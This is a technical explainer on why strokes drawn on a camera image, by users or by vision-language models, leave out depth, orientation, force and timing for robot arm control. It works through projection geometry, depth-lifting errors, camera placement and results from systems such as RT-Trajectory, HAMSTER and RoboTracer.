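# What drawings on a camera image cannot tell a robot: depth, orientation, force and timing

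## What a drawn stroke tells a robot and what a task requires

A user can instruct a robot arm by drawing a line, called a stroke, on a still image from the robot's camera, usually on a tablet or computer screen. The stroke shows where the arm should move, and software turns it into motion. In some systems, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, supplies the stroke instead of the user. The method requires very little of the user, but a line on an image is two-dimensional, and handling real objects also requires depth, a suitable grip, the right amount of force and some control over timing.

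Suppose a cup of water and an empty bowl stand on a table in front of a robot. A user draws a line from the cup to the bowl, wanting the robot to pick up the cup and pour. Another person would probably understand this from the line alone, but the robot has to determine all of the following at every moment of the motion.

| Quantity | Numbers | In the pouring task | What the stroke gives |
|---|---|---|---|
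| Position of the gripper | 3 | Beside the cup, then above the bowl | Two image coordinates |
| Orientation of the gripper | 3 | Level while carrying, tilted while pouring | Nothing |
| Gripper opening | 1 | Open on approach, closed around the cup | Nothing |
| Contact force | 1 or more | Firm enough to hold the cup without crushing it | Nothing |
| Time | 1 | Slow enough not to spill | Nothing |

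Robot learning commonly uses seven numbers, six for the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) and one for its opening. *A tutorial note on collecting simulated data for vision-language-action models* (2025) describes how RT-X, a pooled collection of recordings from different robots, stores every action as x, y, z, roll, pitch, yaw and gripper, whichever arm performed it. *LUMOS* (2025), a system that learns from demonstrations and language, uses the same seven, expressed as changes from one step to the next. Neither list includes force, and timing is represented only by the order and pace of the commands. Even the recordings that robots learn from can therefore leave out part of what pouring needs.

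If we count force as a single number (a full description of contact would need more), the total is nine, and the stroke supplies two. Those two matter least in the second half of the task. The stroke guides the robot fairly well while it carries the cup across the table, but once the cup is over the bowl, the gripper mostly turns in place, so the entire pour happens at the last few pixels of the line.

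### Why people draw anyway

Kinesthetic teaching and teleoperation capture far more of a motion than a drawing does, because both record the gripper's full pose as it changes. In kinesthetic teaching the user pushes the arm through the task by hand, and in teleoperation the user steers it with a joystick or a similar device. However, as Zhi, Zhang and Johnson-Roberson (2023) point out in *Instructing Robots by Sketching*, kinesthetic teaching requires physical handling of the robot, and teleoperation requires proficiency with extra hardware. In *RoboPrompt*, a system for correcting a robot with drawings while it works, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) also argue that the hardware and training behind teleoperation will hinder everyday users. They acknowledge that a drawing carries only partial information, whereas a teleoperator supplies complete six-dimensional actions with their timing.

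*L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) compared drawing with teleoperation as ways to teach a robot arm to scoop from a bowl and to drop a block in a bin. The 12 participants had never used a drawing interface, but after five minutes of practice they could make about 20 drawings in the time that 10 physical demonstrations took, and two thirds of them said they preferred drawing to teleoperation. Some of the time was saved because software rearranged the objects in the picture between drawings, while participants had to move the objects by hand between teleoperated demonstrations. The drawing condition also included one physical demonstration for every four drawings, so the study does not show that drawings suffice on their own.

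Speaking to the robot would be quicker still, but words describe places and paths poorly. "Pour it into the bowl" gives the goal but not the route, and if there are two bowls on the table, it may not be clear which one is meant. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2025) found that their drawing-guided robot was more robust than a language-guided one when the spoken goal was ambiguous, and performed about equally well in straightforward settings. Their users drew the finished scene rather than a line of motion, so the result applies to strokes only by analogy. In *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*, Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) argue for strokes in particular, using a system they call RT-Trajectory. A robot that has learned spoken commands for picking and placing will struggle with "fold the towel" because the sentence is new to it. But the arm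 moves in much the same way for both tasks, so the motions look alike when drawn as lines.

### From the room to the picture

The reason a stroke has only two coordinates lies in how a camera forms an image. In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a single small opening and lands on a flat surface, the image plane. That plane is also the surface the user draws on. Let X be a point's distance to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y its distance below it, and Z its distance out in front of the camera. The point appears in the image at

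u = f X/Z, v = f Y/Z

where u and v are pixel coordinates counted from the centre of the picture and f is the focal length, expressed in pixels. Real lenses bend the picture a little, especially towards the edges, and the model ignores this.

With f = 600, a gripper 10 centimetres to the right and half a metre away appears at u = 600 × 0.1/0.5 = 120. A gripper 20 centimetres to the right and one metre away also appears at u = 600 × 0.2/1.0 = 120. If its vertical offset from the camera's axis doubles too, both positions fall on the same pixel, as does every other position on the camera ray, the straight line from the camera through that pixel. A dot drawn on the image therefore stands for a whole ray, and a stroke stands for a sheet of rays fanning out from the lens. The gripper could follow countless different paths across that sheet and trace the same line in the image.

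To use any of this, the robot needs a calibrated camera, one whose focal length and position relative to the robot are known. The arm's controller measures from the robot's base, while the equation uses distances from the lens, so software needs the camera's position to convert between the two. Mehta and colleagues observe that neither this conversion nor the division by Z loses information as long as Z is recorded. The image doesn't record Z, so calibration gives the exact ray for every pixel but not where on that ray the gripper should be.

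Depth appears in the projection equation but drops out of the result. The equation has no terms for orientation, gripper opening, force or time, because it maps a single point to a single pixel. For example, if the gripper turns about its own centre, as it roughly does in pouring, the centre's pixel coordinates u and v stay the same.

### Converting a drawing or conditioning on it

Researchers have used drawings in two ways. One is to convert the drawing into a path in space for the robot to follow. *Instructing Robots by Sketching* does this with geometry. The system treats the user's strokes as a spread of likely positions that shifts over time, traces camera rays from the image to find the matching regions of the room, and fits a family of three-dimensional motions to those regions. *AnyUser* (2026), built for household robots, likewise maps a sketch on a photograph into the three-dimensional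 scene and plans a collision-free motion from it.

A neural network can do the conversion instead of explicit ray geometry. In *Sketch-to-Skill*, Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a network that takes two drawings of one motion, made from different viewpoints, and returns a smooth curve in space. Mehta and colleagues trained one that assigns a position in space to each pixel of a single drawing. All these systems produce a three-dimensional path before the arm moves, so they need a source for every value the path requires. Mehta and colleagues get orientation and gripper opening from the user, through three sliders that rotate the gripper at a chosen point on the line and two buttons that open and close it.

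The other way is to leave the drawing as it is and give it to a learned controller, called a low-level policy. At each step, the policy takes in the drawing and a new camera image and outputs the next motor command, until the task is over. It never computes a path in space. Gu and colleagues' system stacks the drawing onto each camera frame as an extra image. For the cup and bowl, such a policy would use the line and the current view of the table to produce a complete command at each step, including the tilt, whether or not the user had thought about it.

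Gu and colleagues compared the two approaches on motions they extracted from videos of human hands. A planner that executed the extracted poses exactly picked up the object in 42 percent of trials, against 94 percent for the policy, which received only a flat line with timing and gripper marks. On neater paths, which a language model had written as code, the two were close at picking (83 and 89 percent), and the planner did better at opening drawers (71 percent against 60). Following a path exactly seems to hurt most when the path is rough, as hand-drawn strokes are. The policy can adjust to what the camera shows, but the user no longer knows which path the arm will take.

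Some systems combine the approaches. Mehta and colleagues first convert the drawings and then train a policy on the converted paths, so the robot needs no drawing when it does the task. In RoboPrompt, a small trained network turns the drawing into a draft of full motor commands, which the robot's ordinary policy then refines.

### How a policy learns to follow a line

Most of these policies come from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The recordings consist of pairs of a situation s (camera image, arm position) and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. Training adjusts the policy π to match the demonstrator's actions as closely as possible. In the version that Mehta and colleagues use, it minimises the sum of ‖π(s) − a‖², the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, over all the pairs. This sum doesn't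 measure whether the task succeeded. A policy trained on a thousand pours learns what the demonstrator's arm did in similar situations, so how well it pours depends on how well the demonstrator poured.

For a policy to make use of a drawing, each demonstration needs a drawing to go with it, and large collections of demonstrations have none. Gu and colleagues solved this by computing the drawings afterwards. Their data consisted of about 73,000 demonstrations of kitchen tasks, which people had recorded by teleoperation. For each one, the software

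1. reads the position of the gripper's centre at every time step from the robot's own sensors,
2. projects each position into the camera image with the known camera parameters, as in the equation above,
3. joins neighbouring points with straight lines on a blank picture.

The result is a trace, a sequence of image points for the gripper's path, which looks like something a person might have drawn. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy with the trace as an additional input. The method needs no manual annotation and works with any existing collection of demonstrations that includes camera parameters, as long as neither the camera nor the robot's base moved during a demonstration. *LineRides* (2026), which applies the idea to a bicycle robot, credits Gu and colleagues with the first arm policy conditioned on such sketches. Later systems use the same method with small changes. Gu and colleagues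 also add colours and circles to the line to restore some of the information lost in projection.

During training, the policy receives a flat trace and must output a full seven-number action that matches the demonstration. The trace doesn't specify all seven numbers, so the policy has to infer the rest from the camera image and from what demonstrators usually did.

Real strokes also differ from computed traces because people wobble, overshoot and start in slightly the wrong place, so Zou and colleagues randomly shift and rescale their training traces. This makes a policy more tolerant of imprecise drawing within the image, but it adds no information about depth or tilt.

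### Lines that models draw

A VLM that draws in place of the user produces the same kind of line. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HAMSTER*, trained a VLM with 13 billion parameters to answer an image and an instruction with a list of points, each giving two image coordinates and whether the gripper is open or closed. The training paths came from simulated and real robot recordings, using the projection just described. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026) obtains its training traces without camera parameters. A VLM finds the gripper in each frame of a demonstration video, and the pixel coordinates of the centre of the box around it become the next point.

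The gaps are the same because the format is the same. Li and colleagues write that 2D paths "cannot communicate nuances such as force or rotation". Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath (2026) met a related problem in *GT-VLA*, where a trained network draws traces towards a target chosen by a VLM. The trace for picking something up looks much like the trace for putting it down, but the gripper has to do opposite things at the end, so they gave each skill its own action network.

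A policy that receives only the drawn line gets none of the other information available to whoever or whatever produced it. In one test, Gu and colleagues had a language model write code that generated a series of 3D gripper poses, then drew those poses on the camera image as a trace. The code specified a depth and an orientation for every point, but the trace omitted the orientations and included height only in the version of the system that encodes it as a colour.

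## Depth along the camera ray

If a user marks the pixel (u, v), the gripper belongs somewhere on the camera ray through it, at a position of the form

(X, Y, Z) = Z × (u/f, v/f, 1)

where the depth Z is unknown.

On an image from a camera with focal length f = 600 pixels, a dot 150 pixels to the right of centre could mark a point 150 × 0.8/600 = 0.20 m to the right at a depth of 0.8 m, or one 0.30 m to the right at a depth of 1.2 m. These two points are 0.41 m apart.

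### One stroke, many paths

Every point along a stroke has its own unknown Z. Suppose the user draws a level line from 150 pixels left of centre to 150 pixels right of it. A gripper that stays 0.8 m from the camera travels 40 cm while following the line, and one that stays at 1.2 m travels 60 cm. If the gripper starts at 0.8 m and ends at 1.2 m, it travels 64 cm on a slant. It could also weave back and forth between the two depths and trace the same line on the image.

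A robot can rule out depths that it can't reach. *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (2025), which turns lines drawn by a reasoning model into arm motions, gives each ray a near limit and a far limit. Limits of 0.8 m and 1.2 m would not rule out any of the 41 cm of ray in the example above. The system also treats each drawn point as the centre of a small blur, so the point becomes a narrow cone in the room. It needs a second view to determine where in the cone the gripper should go.

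When the camera is tilted downwards, an upward line on its image can mean either "lift the cup" or "push it to the back of the table". Suppose the camera points 45 degrees downwards at a gripper one metre away on a table. Raising the gripper by 10 cm shifts it 7.1 cm towards the top of the picture and brings it 7.1 cm closer to the lens, so it moves up the image by 600 × 0.071/0.929, or about 46 pixels. Moving it 10 cm away across the table produces the same 7.1 cm shift but takes it 7.1 cm farther from the lens, so it moves up by 600 × 0.071/1.071, or about 40 pixels. A freehand line could easily be off by six pixels, and if the gripper moves 11.6 cm away instead of 10, the difference disappears.

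Depth is also ambiguous for robots that steer by camera images. In visual servoing, a controller moves the arm until certain points on it, called keypoints, appear where they do in a goal picture. In one test in *Utilizing Inpainting for Keypoint Detection for Vision-Based Control of Robotic Manipulators* (2026), the goal required the arm to move away from its single camera, but the controller first drove it towards the camera. The keypoints along that route looked almost the same as in the goal picture. Using more keypoints, spread more widely, fixed the problem, presumably because the spacing between points on the arm shrinks in the image as the arm recedes. A stroke drawn on the image marks only one point of the gripper at a time, so it provides no spacing to compare.

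A policy that takes the stroke as an input can look for clues to depth in the rest of the image, such as the surface an object rests on. Gu and colleagues found that their policy struggled to do this when it was given only 2D traces and had to pick objects up from a chair, at a height not covered in training. Zhong and colleagues randomly remove the trace from some of their training images, because following it blindly can do harm when depth, occlusion or contact matters. Their policy therefore also learns to act from the scene alone. This makes a misleading trace less dangerous, but it doesn't recover the depth the user intended.

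### What a depth camera measures

A depth camera records, for each pixel, the distance to the first surface that the ray meets. If the user draws a path through empty air, that surface is whatever lies behind the path, often the table, so the recorded distance is not the path's missing Z. Mehta and colleagues argue that, for this reason, a depth camera would not help with drawings. The user can show how far left or right the robot should go, but not how far into the scene.

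Some drawings do refer to the surfaces behind their pixels. In *Teaching Robots Where To Go And How To Act With Human Sketches* (2024), an operator outlines regions on camera images, and software uses the measured depth of every enclosed pixel to locate the matching part of the room. The robot then uses these regions to decide where to position its mobile base.

The two ends of a pick-and-place stroke come close to this, since they lie on the object and its destination. Even there, the camera measures the depth to the front of a cup, while the gripper's centre should end up near the middle of the cup, so for a cup 8 cm wide the measured depth may be about 4 cm too short.

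Between the ends, the error grows with the height of the gripper. Let the camera be at height H above the table, let the gripper be at height h, and let D be the horizontal distance between them. Lifting by surface depth slides the gripper's position down its ray until it reaches the table, which puts it too far from the camera by

D × h/(H − h)

The tilted camera in the example above has D = H = 0.71 m, so a point 10 cm above the table lands 11.6 cm too far away, and one 20 cm above it lands 28 cm too far. If the user imagines an arc that carries a cup 20 cm above the table, the lifted path is a flat curve along the tabletop that bulges away from the camera, matching the shadow the intended path would cast if the camera were a lamp.

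Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *3D HAMSTER*, call this the "graffiti effect", because the path clings to the scene like paint on a wall. They describe it as a problem with HAMSTER, in which a VLM draws a path for a separate low-level policy. HAMSTER's policies work from a point cloud, a set of coloured points made by placing each image pixel in 3D space at its measured depth. Li and colleagues paint the VLM's path onto the image, so the painted pixels automatically get the depth of the table and the objects, and the system never chooses a depth for the path itself.

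A policy could in principle learn to correct for this. Li and colleagues train theirs on paths projected from the gripper's true positions, so the training examples pair the same distortion with the arm's actual motions. Hwang and colleagues reply that the policy has trouble distinguishing a path on the surface from the surface itself. They show two real pick-and-place attempts that failed this way. In both, the path looks reasonable from the main camera, but from a second viewpoint, it is visibly stuck to the surfaces in the scene.

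An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that drawn paths cause problems besides missing depth. One of their policies, RVT-2, redraws the point cloud from several virtual viewpoints before choosing an action, and they suspect that this breaks the painted line into fragments. When they supplied the path as a separate image instead of painting it over the photograph, fully successful trials rose from 7 to 10 out of 10, and from 4 to 9 out of 10 with the camera in a new position. The separate image contained no depth, so the gain can't have come from a more accurate path in space. The line may have been easier for the policy to process. With ten trials per condition, the size of the gain is uncertain.

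Lifting by surface depth is also sensitive to small errors in the drawing. *ReLift* (2026), which converts tracks of moving points in video into three dimensions, distinguishes pixel errors, which change the direction of the ray, from depth errors, which move the point along it. Near the edge of an object, a small pixel error can cause a large depth error, because the depth may come from the wrong surface. With the tilted camera, one pixel normally corresponds to 1.7 mm at a distance of one metre. But at the rim of a bowl 8 cm high, moving one pixel can take the point from the rim to the table behind it, 12 cm farther along the ray. A stroke drawn along the rim could jump between the rim and the table several times when lifted.

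*3DWay* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the same two objections to waypoints lifted into 3D using measured depth: depth noise disturbs them, and their positions in free space remain ambiguous. A better sensor would reduce the noise but not the ambiguity, because even a perfect sensor would measure the distance to the table behind a waypoint, not to the waypoint itself.

Another option is to ignore the surfaces and place the whole stroke at one depth. In *WorldCraft* (2026), a system for generating interactive video, a user clicks an object and sketches a path for it. The system places the path on a plane parallel to the image at a chosen reference depth. This avoids the jumps at edges and is accurate when the object moves parallel to the image, but if the camera is tilted, the plane is tilted too. The table below applies three rules to the 46-pixel upward line from the earlier example.

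| Rule for choosing depth | Height gained | Distance moved away from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Straight up, as the user intended | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| Depth of the surface behind the pixel | 0 cm | 11.6 cm |
| Constant depth of one metre | 5.4 cm | 5.4 cm |

All three results lie on the same camera ray, so they look identical on the user's screen.

### Choosing where to put the camera

How much a drawing leaves out depends on where the camera stands. If the gripper moves mostly across the picture, the stroke captures most of the motion, but if it moves mostly towards or away from the lens, the stroke captures very little. Mehta and colleagues turn this into a number. They take a large sample of positions that the gripper could occupy, express them in the camera's own coordinates (x and y across the picture, z out from the lens), and define the loss as

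I_loss = Var(z)/(Var(x) + Var(y) + Var(z))

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The loss is the share of the total variance that lies along the camera's viewing direction. It depends on the camera and the robot's workspace, not on any particular drawing.

Mehta and colleagues minimize the loss with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most and least. They sample positions uniformly from only the region the robot will use, since a wall or the table may rule out much of the arm's reach. They then compute the covariance matrix, a 3 × 3 table of how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are three perpendicular directions, and the matching eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ are the variances along them. The best camera points along the direction with the smallest variance, which leaves a loss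 of λ₃/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃).

Suppose the gripper's positions have a standard deviation of 20 cm along the length of a table, 15 cm across its width and 5 cm in height. The variances are 400, 225 and 25 square centimetres, which add up to 650. A camera looking straight down, the direction of least spread, loses 25/650 of the total variance, or 3.8 percent. A camera looking along the length of the table loses 400/650, or 61.5 percent. A camera facing across the width and tilted 45 degrees downwards loses 125/650, or 19 percent.

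The method is a sound way to compare viewpoints for the same workspace. Turning the camera doesn't change the total variance, so the viewpoint with the smallest percentage also has the smallest spread in depth. Users don't have to do anything extra, whereas the alternatives that Mehta and colleagues mention require them to type in heights or make a second drawing. The percentage is much less useful for judging whether a drawing will be good enough for the task.

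In the example, the 3.8 percent that the best camera loses is all of the gripper's height. The standard deviation of that height is still 5 cm, so a robot that always assumed the average height would typically be wrong by about that much. Gu and colleagues note that picks fail when the gripper is only a few centimetres off. For the hidden spread to fall to 1 cm with the other two spreads unchanged, the loss would have to fall to 0.16 percent. The percentage also doesn't depend on scale, so a workspace three times as large in every direction would have the same 3.8 percent loss but a hidden spread of 15 cm.

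The view from above also makes lifting hard to draw. A gripper that rises vertically directly below the lens stays on the same pixel, so its path is a dot. If the gripper is 15 cm to the side and one metre below the lens, raising it by 10 cm moves its image from 90 to 100 pixels off centre, and a user would have to draw the whole lift within ten pixels. One task that Mehta and colleagues tested was to pick up a cube and raise it above a set height. Variance weights every position equally, but a grasp may depend on a few centimetres of height at one moment, and height may hardly matter for the rest of the motion.

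The formula omits an error caused by perspective. At 150 pixels from the centre with f = 600, each centimetre of depth error shifts the position sideways by a quarter of a centimetre. Moving the camera farther away and zooming in would reduce this effect because the rays would be more nearly parallel, but the variances would stay the same, so the loss would not reflect the improvement.

The formula can also overstate the problem. If the robot only pushes a bowl across the table, the gripper stays at one height and each ray crosses that height once, so every pixel has a single correct depth. Yet for the tilted camera and the same spread across the table, the formula gives a loss of 18 percent. The task is affected only by how much the depth can still vary once the pixel is known, and here it can't vary at all.

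### Learning one position for each pixel

Even with the best viewpoint, software still has to choose a depth for each point of the stroke. Mehta and colleagues train a neural network to do this. Before anyone draws, the software

1. samples gripper positions uniformly from the workspace,
2. projects each position into the image with the known camera parameters,
3. trains the network f to recover the position P from its pixel p, by minimising the sum of ‖f(p) − P‖² over all the samples.

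The process is automatic and doesn't depend on the task, but it does depend on the camera, which Mehta and colleagues keep fixed throughout training and testing. They need a calibrated camera to generate the samples, so they could calculate the ray for each pixel directly. The network adds only the choice of one point on that ray.

The squared error determines which point the network outputs. Suppose two of the samples fall on the same pixel, one 4 cm above the table and the other 16 cm above it. The network can give only one answer for that pixel. If the answer is m cm above the table, its squared error in height is (m − 4)² + (m − 16)², which is smallest at m = 10. With many samples, the error is smallest at the average of all the sampled positions on the ray. This follows from the loss that Mehta and colleagues minimise, although they do not describe their map as an average. A real network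 only approximates this average.

Each pixel maps to one point in the room, so the points together form a single curved sheet, and every stroke ends up on it. Mehta and colleagues expect a curved sheet to fit the robot's positions at least as well as the flat plane from principal component analysis, with a loss no larger than I_loss. For pushing a bowl, a sheet at the right height would fit perfectly. But uniform samples fill the whole workspace, so at first the sheet passes through the middle of the workspace.

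Suppose the workspace is a layer 20 cm deep above the table, and the user draws a line on the tilted camera's image that ends at the base of a cube, at the spot where the camera points. Averaging along the ray puts the end of the path about 9 cm above the table and 9 cm too close to the camera, so a gripper sent there would miss the cube. The average is slightly below the middle of the layer because a pixel covers more space farther from the camera, so more samples fall there.

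This error is easy to miss because Mehta and colleagues use the same network to locate the objects. The network converts the cube's pixel in the same way as the end of the stroke, so in the converted data the cube also floats 9 cm above the table, and the gripper reaches it exactly. The software then treats any object within a set distance of a closed gripper as moving with it. Every drawn grasp can therefore succeed in the data, even when the same motion would fail on the real arm.

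Physical demonstrations bring the sheet closer to where the task takes place. For each one, the robot's sensors record the gripper's true position, and projecting that position onto the image gives the matching pixel. Mehta and colleagues continue training the network on these pairs, then use the updated map to convert all the original drawings again. If the demonstrations show the gripper closing 3 cm above the table, the average height for those pixels moves down towards 3 cm. A few demonstrations can therefore correct the depth of many drawings without the user redrawing anything.

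In a test with expert users on two short tasks, lifting a cube and pushing a bowl, policies trained on both drawings and demonstrations did significantly better than policies trained on drawings alone. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more accurate depth, because the demonstrations also trained the policy directly and included real contact with the objects.

The corrected map still gives one position for each pixel. Suppose the gripper in the demonstrations picks up a cube at a height of 3 cm and later carries it back across the same pixel at 15 cm. If 30 recorded positions are at 3 cm and 10 are at 15 cm, their average is 6 cm, which may be too high for the grasp and too low to clear an obstacle on the way back. The network receives only the pixel, so it gives both passes the same height. It could separate them if it also received the gripper's state, or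 how far along the stroke each point lies.

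## Marking height or depth on the stroke

A user who draws a line usually has some idea how high the gripper should go, so the drawing program can prompt for the height. Gu and colleagues did this in 2023 with RT-Trajectory, which has two versions. In the 2D version, the policy receives a flat line with timing and gripper marks. In the 2.5D version, the line's colour also shows the gripper's height at each point.

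To make a 2.5D drawing, the user draws the line with a mouse, selects some pixels and enters a height for each one. The software assigns each height to the nearest point on the line and interpolates the rest. Suppose the robot has to carry a cup over a milk carton to a bowl, and the user enters 5 cm at the cup and 15 cm at the bowl. If the heights rise evenly, the path is only 10 cm up at the halfway point and hits a 20 cm carton there. The user can prevent this by entering a third height at the carton that is high enough to clear it. For training, the software takes the heights from the gripper's recorded positions instead.

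### What the colour preserves

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel: red, green and blue. Gu and colleagues use the red channel for time and the green channel for height, which they scale to

g = (h − h_min)/(h_max − h_min)

where h is the gripper's height relative to the robot's base. They don't define h_min and h_max, and the choice determines whether the drawing conveys absolute height.

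If the two limits are fixed for the whole workspace, each shade of green stands for one height. With a range of one metre and the usual 256 shades, neighbouring shades are about 4 mm apart, which is precise enough for most grasps. If the limits are the lowest and highest points of each path, the colours show only the shape of the motion. A lift from 5 to 25 cm and a lift from 45 to 65 cm would have identical colours. Separate limits for each path are plausible because Gu and colleagues scale time separately for each recording, dividing by its total number of steps.

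Under that reading, the robot could use its known starting height to recover some of the lost information, but this gives only one equation with two unknowns, h_min and h_max. If the line starts at the brightest green and fades to the darkest, the colors show that the gripper should descend, but not how far.

### From a height to a point in the room

Suppose the drawing does convey absolute height. Let the camera be at height H, and let the ray through a pixel point downwards at an angle θ below horizontal. The ray reaches height h at a horizontal distance from the camera of

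D = (H − h)/tan θ

so each height picks out one point on the ray. Take the 46-pixel upward line from the earlier example, where the camera is 71 cm above the table and tilted 45 degrees downwards. The ray through the end of that line points 40.6 degrees below horizontal. If the user enters 10 cm, the gripper ends up directly above its starting point. If the user enters zero, it ends up 11.6 cm farther back on the table. A single number decides between lifting the cup and pushing it.

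An error of Δh in the height shifts the point horizontally by Δh/tan θ, where θ is the ray's angle below the horizontal. A 1 cm error causes no horizontal shift if the ray points straight down, but it shifts the point by 1 cm at 45 degrees, 1.7 cm at 30 degrees and 5.7 cm at 10 degrees. Every point on a level ray has the same height, so entering a height can't determine which point is meant.

The angle also varies within a single picture. If the tilted camera's image is 480 pixels tall and its focal length is 600 pixels, the rays range from 67 degrees below horizontal at the bottom edge to 23 degrees at the top. The same 1 cm height error shifts the point horizontally by 0.4 cm at the bottom and 2.3 cm at the top, so typed heights are least reliable at the far side of the table.

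Distance from the camera doesn't have this weakness, because each value of Z identifies one point on any ray, level or not. But people probably find it harder to judge how far a point in the air is from a lens than how high it is above a table.

Gu and colleagues' policy doesn't calculate these points, but it should still have trouble with shallow rays, where similar shades of green stand for points that are far apart.

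### Tests of the 2D and 2.5D versions

Gu and colleagues tested both versions on seven tasks that were not in the training data, using lines that people had drawn.

| Task | Scenes | 2D | 2.5D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place fruit in a container | 12 | 75% | 75% |
| Stand an object upright and move it | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Restock a drawer | 12 | 92% | 67% |
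| Pick an object from a chair | 8 | 0% | 38% |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Swivel an office chair | 10 | 0% | 70% |
| Overall | 58 | 50% | 67% |

These percentages correspond to 29 successes for the 2D version and 39 for the 2.5D version. All ten extra successes came from the two chair tasks. On the other 40 scenes, each version succeeded 29 times.

The unfamiliar height of the seat probably explains the failures at picking from a chair, but it can't be the whole reason for the failures with the swivel chair. In one swivel-chair example, a search of the training data for the motions closest to the robot's path in three dimensions found recordings of ordinary tabletop moves that matched it well. The 2D policy may have been unable to tell whether the line meant pushing forward or lifting.

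That confusion did occur in another test. Gu and colleagues gave both policies the same line, generated by code that a language model wrote. The 2.5D policy lifted the object, while the 2D policy moved it deeper into the scene. This single example doesn't show how often a policy makes the mistake.

With so few scenes per task, most of the differences in the table could be chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two policies were equally good. That probability is about 0.003 for the swivel chair, 0.2 for picking from a chair and 0.3 for restocking the drawer, where the 2.5D version had 8 successes and the other version had 11. If the drop on the drawer task is real, the policy may have followed slightly wrong heights instead of inferring the height from the image.

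The way Gu and colleagues chose the test drawings may also have favoured the 2.5D version. For each scene, they tried up to a fixed number of drawings on a separate 2.5D policy and kept the first that worked, or the last if none did. They then gave the chosen drawings to the policies under test. A drawing could pass this selection because its heights resolved an ambiguity in the line, and the 2D policy would then receive the ambiguous line without the heights. The selection probably also raised both versions' scores above what a user would get on a first attempt.

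Adding height made almost no difference when the lines came from other sources. With lines from videos of human hands, the 2.5D version succeeded at picking one more time in 18 attempts, and the two versions folded towels equally well. With lines from code written by a language model, the two versions scored the same at picking and at opening drawers. The training data included both picking and drawer opening, so the policy had probably already learned suitable heights for them. Typed heights seem most useful when the robot works somewhere its training did not cover.

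### Depth traces from vision-language models

A VLM, rather than the user, can supply the missing depth. An early method, PIVOT (Nasiriany, Xia and colleagues, 2024), drew candidate motions on the image for a VLM to choose from, and used the size and colour of circles to show depth. These circles make it easy to tell which of two points is nearer, but not by how many centimetres.

Newer models write depth as a number in a depth trace, a list of points (u, v, d) where u and v are image coordinates and d is the distance in front of the camera (Z in the projection equation). With a calibrated camera, software can convert each point directly into a position in the room. The path can then pass through empty air, whereas a path that takes its depth from the visible surface stays on the table.

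In *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced RoboTracer, a model that describes a motion with 6 to 12 (u, v, d) points. They chose this format over room coordinates so that the model would not have to learn each camera's geometry. The format also makes data easy to reuse, because deleting d turns a depth trace into a flat one. With (u, v, d), the model's error on flat traces was about a third lower than with room coordinates, but it solved only one more 3D planning problem in 100.

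Estimating d from one photograph is difficult because the image does not fix the scale of the scene. A model kitchen and a real one can produce the same picture, so a VLM has to judge the scale from familiar objects. Zhou and colleagues train theirs to do this with an extra output s, a factor that converts relative sizes into metres, and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

0.1 × (log ŝ − log s*)²

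Here ŝ is the predicted factor and s* is the true one. The logarithms make the penalty depend on their ratio, so a 10 percent overestimate receives the same penalty in a small scene as in a large one. RoboTracer can also take the focal length or a depth map as input when the robot has them.

Zhou and colleagues then improve the model with reinforcement learning. One reward divides every depth by the largest depth in the scene and compares the ends of the predicted trace with the correct ones. For each end, this reward is one minus the squared error. In a scene 2 m deep, a depth error of 5 cm becomes 0.025, which lowers the reward only from 1 to 0.9994. A second set of rewards therefore checks the steps that lead to the answer, such as locating an object or measuring its height.

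Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 100 photographs of cluttered rooms and tabletops. A trace succeeded if it started on the right object, ended in the right place and hit nothing on the way. The smaller RoboTracer, with two billion parameters, solved 31 of the 100 problems from colour images alone before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with the endpoint and other outcome rewards raised this to 33, and adding the rewards for intermediate steps raised it to 39. With a depth map and the focal length as further inputs, the model solved 45. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose VLM, solved 3. It put the end of the path in the right part of the image in 33 cases, but in the right part of the three-dimensional scene in only 16.

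*RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), from the BAAI RoboBrain team, describes a model that produces the same kind of trace from a colour image alone. The team trained it once on Nvidia chips and once on Moore Threads chips, using almost the same recipe. The two versions solved 44 and 36 problems on Zhou and colleagues' 100-image benchmark, so a gap of fewer than eight problems is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

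The training data also limits the precision of such models. Zhou and colleagues took many traces from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and found that the recorded camera positions were often wrong. To check them, they projected the gripper into the image and compared its known depth with the depth measured at that pixel. They accepted a camera position if the two depths agreed to within 5 cm in more than a third of the frames. This and other filters reduced about 117,000 videos to about 20,500 usable motions. A model trained on these recordings can still learn errors of several centimetres.

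In one part of the training, which applies directly to user drawings, Zhou and colleagues give the model an image, an instruction and a finished 2D trace, and train it to fill in the depths. The instruction can clarify an ambiguous line, such as whether an upward line means lifting or pushing away. However, the training traces are computed, so a wobbly hand-drawn stroke would be a harder test.

### How 3D HAMSTER predicts depth

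3D HAMSTER, by Hwang and colleagues, connects a planner of this kind to a policy that controls the arm. It is a successor to HAMSTER, in which Li and colleagues had a VLM draw a 2D path. HAMSTER calls its VLM only once or a few times per task and leaves the rest to a faster low-level policy. Li and colleagues list the lack of 3D predictions as a limitation.

The new planner starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM with eight billion parameters, and also receives a depth map from the robot's camera. The map gives distances to surfaces, not to the path, but the planner can use them as a reference. If the map shows that the table is 1.1 m away at some pixel, the planner can learn from recorded motions how far in front of the table the gripper usually passes.

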